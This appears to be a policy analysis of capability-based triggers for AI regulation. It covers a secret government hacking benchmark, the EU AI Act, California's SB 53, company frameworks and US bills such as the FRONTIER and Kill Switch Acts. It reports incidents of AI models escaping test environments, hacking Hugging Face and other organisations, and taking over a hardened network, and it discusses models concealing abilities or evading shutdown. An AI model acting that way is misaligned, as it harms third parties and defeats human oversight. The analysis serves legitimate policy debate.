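| Names of trusted partners | Customer relationships stay confidential | Favouritism is harder to detect |

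Errors in the tasks are a serious concern because AISI, an experienced tester, has disclosed several of its own. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks in the NSA's benchmark are impossible because of a set-up error. A model that solves 62 of the 90 working tasks would score 62%, although its real success rate is about 69%. With a cut-off of 65%, the government would wrongly exempt it. The NSA's staff might find the mistake by reading transcripts, but outside researchers can't look for it, and a developer without access to the tasks may not know there is anything to dispute.

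Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have had models assessed before. Suppose a large developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, that closely follows the government's. Each time it learns whether a model is covered, it can rule out part of the range in which the cut-off might lie. If it could choose models that halved the range every time, seven answers would locate the cut-off to within one point. Real scores are noisy and no company submits that many versions, but the leading developers will gradually learn roughly where the cut-off is, which a start-up that has never had a model assessed has no chance to do.

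The government's strongest argument for withholding the list of trusted partners is that the list comes from confidential customer lists. Publishing it might also help attackers identify which organisations are using a powerful model to look for holes in their own systems. But an administration could use the power to choose partners to favour its political allies. The Center for American Progress gives the example of one that grants early access to the Republican National Committee and refuses it to the Democratic one. Publishing the selection criteria would reduce this risk without naming any partners.

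More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

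Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the government keeps its most sensitive tests classified but publishes a simpler screen, based on training compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This is close to the two-stage design, with the second stage kept secret.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

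The NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this concentrates too much authority in one agency, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. An agency that sets its own standard can also change it to justify a decision it has already made, and if the standard is secret, outsiders will not know.

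The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

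Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For example, the criteria might admit any company that runs a regional power grid and can keep a model secure. A rejected applicant could then point to the criterion it had met.

This would bring in reviewers with the right skills while keeping the tasks secret. But the assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the research centres and already funds much of their work. The centres might readily report a broken task but hesitate to say that the agency's whole approach was poor. It would be better for someone outside the department to choose the assessor and send its full report to cleared members of Congress, with an unclassified summary for the public. The assessors could also test the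 benchmark by running it on models whose hacking abilities AISI had already measured.

### Objections from both directions

The White House says the order helps secure critical infrastructure and the government's own systems without requiring oversight of all new models, which it thinks would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supports the voluntary approach and calls the order a step in the right direction, but he is concerned that it is vague about how models are chosen, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

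Others oppose any mandatory review before release. Lyons (2026) made this case in May in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, when officials were considering a process like drug approval. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs in ways its developers can't predict. He says a government certificate would therefore give a false sense of security, and the cost of getting one would favour established companies over start-ups.

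His first argument is convincing against certifying a model as safe in general, but weaker against a rule about one tested ability. AISI could not have certified GPT-6.2 Astra as safe, but it could show that the model was able to take over a hardened network. His argument about cost is harder to answer, although a threshold that covers only the most capable models would exempt most start-ups.

Lyons prefers to rely on companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits when companies cause harm. He points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a government order. This restriction is good evidence that a company can act responsibly, but not that every competitor would. Lawsuits may deter carelessness, but they can't undo a major cyberattack, and victims often can't find out which model an attacker used.

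The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is more worried about political power. If a company can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to what the model says about politics. This concern became more serious in June and July, when the government was able to hold back models even under an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would limit this power. A purely voluntary system needs them less as long as companies really can refuse, but after June 12 it was doubtful that they could.

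A separate article in Just Security makes the opposite criticism. It considers a government benchmark that can detect dangerous hacking abilities a sound basis for action, and faults the administration for not making the review binding. A binding rule would cover companies that decline to take part. But outsiders can't check the benchmark's quality, so Congress would need evidence of its accuracy before giving its results legal force.

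## Test-based triggers in law and company policy

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, and they leave most of the testing to developers. No law in force in either place imposes stricter duties on a developer because its model reached a particular test score. Most thresholds based on test results are in AI companies' own policies. The most detailed bill in Congress would let the government block a model's release without first testing the model.

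| Regime | What brings a model under the rules | Who judges its abilities | What can follow | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, or a Commission decision | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Testing and security duties, fines, removal from the market | Argue that the model poses no systemic risk, ask for a reassessment, or go to the EU courts |
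| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | The developer | Public reports, and fines for breaking the rules | Defend itself if the state's attorney general sues |
| Company safety framework | The company's own capability threshold | The company | Tighter security, safeguards, a delayed release | Rewrite the framework |
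| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with extra duties for the biggest spenders | The developer, a licensed verifier and the Commerce Department | Audits and emergency orders | A hearing at the department, then federal court |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

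The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and poor benchmark results would be an obvious kind of evidence. Alder, the invented model, took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, which is 30 times the EU threshold. Its developer could point out that Alder gave beginners no extra help with biology, but the model's success at hacking would make the presumption hard to rebut.

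The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
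- the number of registered end users

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". This might let the EU cover Birch, the invented model that distillation made powerful with only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But to be designated, a model must match the most advanced models in abilities or impact. If Birch can break into ordinary company networks but is six months behind the leaders, it may be dangerous without meeting that standard. The definition has the same weakness as Cohere's moving threshold, because it compares models with one another when the aim is to limit harm.

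A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act doesn't specify which test scores count as dangerous. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, each developer sets its own "systemic risk tiers". According to the extract in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers must define these tiers by capability and make them measurable. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave.

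The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because it makes a company describe the next level of danger before it has a product at that level to defend. OpenAI, which has signed the code, gave GPT-6.2 Astra the highest cyber rating in its own framework, so it needs to add a higher cyber tier to comply.

The Commission can test a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or withdraw a model. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a capability trigger, but the Commission must decide case by case how bad a result must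 be. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

### The Commission's first cases

The first enforcement under these rules followed incidents rather than test scores. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

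The AI Office sent both companies requests for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

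Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

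The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but a company could reply that it never meant its agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission can point to the duty to assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, a duty that would mean little if everything before a release were exempt. Much may depend on whether the models involved, or earlier versions of them, were already on sale at the time.

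Under a narrow exemption, an escape during a realistic test with the safeguards off, like AISI's in July, could lead to a fine. Companies would then have a reason to contain their tests better, but also a reason to run fewer of the most revealing ones. The Commission could limit the second effect by penalising companies for poor containment and failures to report, but not for eliciting dangerous behaviour in a test.

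### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to any foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

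SB 53 does not take into account how dangerous a model turns out to be when determining whether the model is covered. Birch's maker would have no duties under the law even if Birch could take over a power grid. In their findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this might require another law.

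Test results matter once a model is covered. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model reaches them. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't require a minimum amount of outside testing, so a company could report that outsiders had tested the model for two days and still comply.

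An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capability" separately, as a model's capacity to do things such as give expert help with a biological weapon. The final law moved a similar list into its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The law's findings include no reason for the change. The drafters may have found the separate term redundant, since the list mainly served to explain which risks were catastrophic.

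The change still has a practical effect, because the law now describes what Koessler and colleagues would call a risk, and each company has to work out which capabilities would create it. Alder's 14 break-ins in 20 attempts could show that it had a dangerous capability, but without a risk model they could not show that it might contribute to a single $1 billion attack.

The definition also sensibly excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

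The state's enforcement powers are modest. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption protects a company whose honest test gave a lower result than someone else's. It also makes it harder to punish a company that chose a small token budget and can give a plausible reason for that choice.

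California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the department considered only comments received before June 1, 2026. Legislators would still have to pass any change.

The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets these criteria better than test results do, so replacing the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold with a capability threshold would conflict with much of what the department must consider. The department could more easily recommend a capability threshold as a second stage, which would determine a covered model's duties but not whether the law covers it.

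### Company safety frameworks

METR compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. The table shows how many included each element.

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
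| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| An intention to bring out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

Most of the nine companies with capability thresholds describe them in words. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while risk assessment is still developing. Magic and xAI rely much more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check. But METR does not list either company among the seven it lists as intending to bring out a model's full ability in testing, and a numerical threshold offers little protection if a company can stay below it by testing with little effort.

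OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a threshold leads to precautions. In the version that METR compared, the company identifies ways in which a model could cause severe harm and has an internal safety advisory group approve them. It then sets two levels for each type of danger. These are the levels for biological and chemical weapons:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
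|---|---|---|
| High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Have strong safeguards in place before release, and suitable security during development |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a human | Have safeguards in place during development too, whether or not it plans a release |

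The Critical level matters for models that a company uses internally. If a company only had to add safeguards before release, it could run an extremely dangerous model on its own systems for months without them.

A threshold based on "meaningful help" also needs a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

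Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools, 20% can do it with a free AI model that people can already download, and 22% can do it with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only two over the free model, so its developer could reasonably say that it doesn't uniquely enable anything. If every company compared its new model only with those already available, beginners' success rate could climb from 5% to 60% in small steps without any one model crossing a threshold.

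A fixed baseline prevents this but is harder to test against. People can't easily ignore what they have learned since 2021, and search engines now include AI-written answers. To apply OpenAI's threshold in Alder's biology study, the testers would need to give the comparison group a search engine without AI features.

### What changes when a company's threshold becomes law

A company can revise its threshold without anyone else's agreement because the threshold is its own policy. This flexibility is useful because early thresholds contain mistakes and the tests behind them go out of date. But the company can also revise a threshold because its next product is about to cross it.

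OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This makes some sense, since safeguards on one model achieve less if criminals can use another. But if several companies adopted such a rule, the least careful of them could lead the others to relax their requirements.

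Anthropic has rewritten its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In the version that METR compared, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By April 2026, the threshold covered help to less powerful groups but required a worse outcome. It isn't obvious whether the newer version is stricter or looser, and an outsider would have to test the same models against both versions to find out.

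SB 53 makes these frameworks partly binding by law. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, so ignoring its own threshold breaks the law, but it may still change the threshold. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could change a threshold to allow a release and justify the change only afterward.

If a legislature or agency set the threshold, a company could no longer change it when a product crossed it. The same threshold would apply to every company. A regulator or court would also interpret vague words such as "significantly help", which companies now write and interpret themselves.

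A fixed legal threshold would be harder to correct, though. When Anthropic found that its higher threshold, read literally, covered many existing models, it could plan to rewrite the text. Had the text been in a statute, every developer of such a model would have faced the stricter duties until legislators amended it. Companies would also write more cautiously if their words could become binding. OpenAI might hesitate to rate its next model Critical if the rating brought fines and inspections as well as the burdens it had chosen to accept.

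A reasonable compromise would be for the law to describe the harm and the kind of attacker, and for an agency to set the test and the threshold. Companies could keep stricter thresholds. They could also propose changes to the agency's threshold, but would have to justify them before a model crossed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, comes close to this compromise in one respect. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, including how they identify and assess risk thresholds. The Under Secretary could use that power to require a particular test, although the bill doesn't say so.

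According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill divides developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted documents at any time.

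The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That standard could treat equally dangerous models differently. Suppose two models each carry a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If one is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and the other $5 billion, only the first would pass, even if their test results are identical. The verifier would also need a risk estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

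If the verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

Such an order requires less evidence than it seems to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which is close to California's, already includes any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Read literally, the bill requires the risk to be present even if the disaster is not near. A model that could help someone attack a power grid next year might therefore qualify today, though a court might well give "imminent" its ordinary, stricter meaning.

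The Secretary must put the facts and reasons in writing, but needs a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the question. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish test methods, since no assessment is required without them. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish methods for hacking and biological risks within a year, and to apply them before any final order.

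A developer would have much stronger rights than under Executive Order 14409, which gives it no right to appeal. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the order can take effect first. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. It gets to see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. The decision must come within 30 days of the request.
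3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only on the basis of a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court pauses it.

The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing, and no court could review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge saw the evidence. A provisional order and one final order could last 135 days in total. Open-weight models catch up quickly on cyber tests, so an equally capable one might be free to download by the time the orders expired.

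GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of AISI's hardened network would be strong evidence of the model's ability, but AISI had switched off the safeguards. The Secretary would also have to show that an attacker could get the same help from the released version and cause a large enough disaster in one incident. The bill also allows an order that covers only versions lacking specified safeguards.

An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This would include a distilled model like Birch if the same company or a collaborator had made it. An unrelated firm that distilled the model on its own would probably not be bound. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, and so could not bring such a firm under the bill's other duties either.

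The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, because officials could have given a different reason for them. It would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose or audit catastrophic risks, and the summary lists SB 53 among the laws the bill targets.

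CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's independent reviews. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

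### Shutdown orders and Anthropic's proposal

The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on a model's behavior than on its test scores. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

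The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* in Tom's Hardware. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Because the training threshold is set in dollars at current cloud prices, it would allow more compute as chips became cheaper, even if the models just below it became more dangerous.

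Possible triggers include a model's attempts to conceal its abilities or evade a shutdown, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Taken literally, this description is broad enough to cover an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake.

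Accounts of the bill differ on whether a model must cause harm before a shutdown can be ordered. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and a capability test could help establish whether a system fits that description. Tom's Hardware describes a power to act when a released model causes such harm, in which case the main evidence would be an incident. This matters because a shutdown order that must wait for a catastrophe can only limit the damage.

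Concealed ability would be especially hard to prove, since even AISI's testers could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. An official would need evidence such as a transcript in which the model plans to fail, not just a suspiciously low score. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find proposals for shutdown orders dangerously unclear about who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

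A 2025 Senate bill would instead make testing compulsory. The text on congress.wiki requires developers of covered advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, so a company could no longer avoid an unwelcome result by not submitting its model.

Anthropic has also proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models. Its June 2026 framework would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, as Quartz (2026) reported. It would require independent testing and let governments block or delay releases that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", the wording in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Test results would serve as evidence that a risk is significant before anyone has suffered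 harm.

A law that lets the government block a model could require it to convince a court first. That would protect companies from unexplained restrictions like the one Anthropic suffered in June, but it would raise the risk that a dangerous model stays available. If a judge needed six weeks to weigh disputed test results, the model could be on sale throughout, and if it were open-weight, a later ruling for the government would achieve almost nothing because the release can't be reversed. The FRONTIER Act provides for a short restriction first and a hearing soon after, which suits irreversible releases better. The case for making the government prove its claim first is stronger for a closed model that the company can withdraw within hours.
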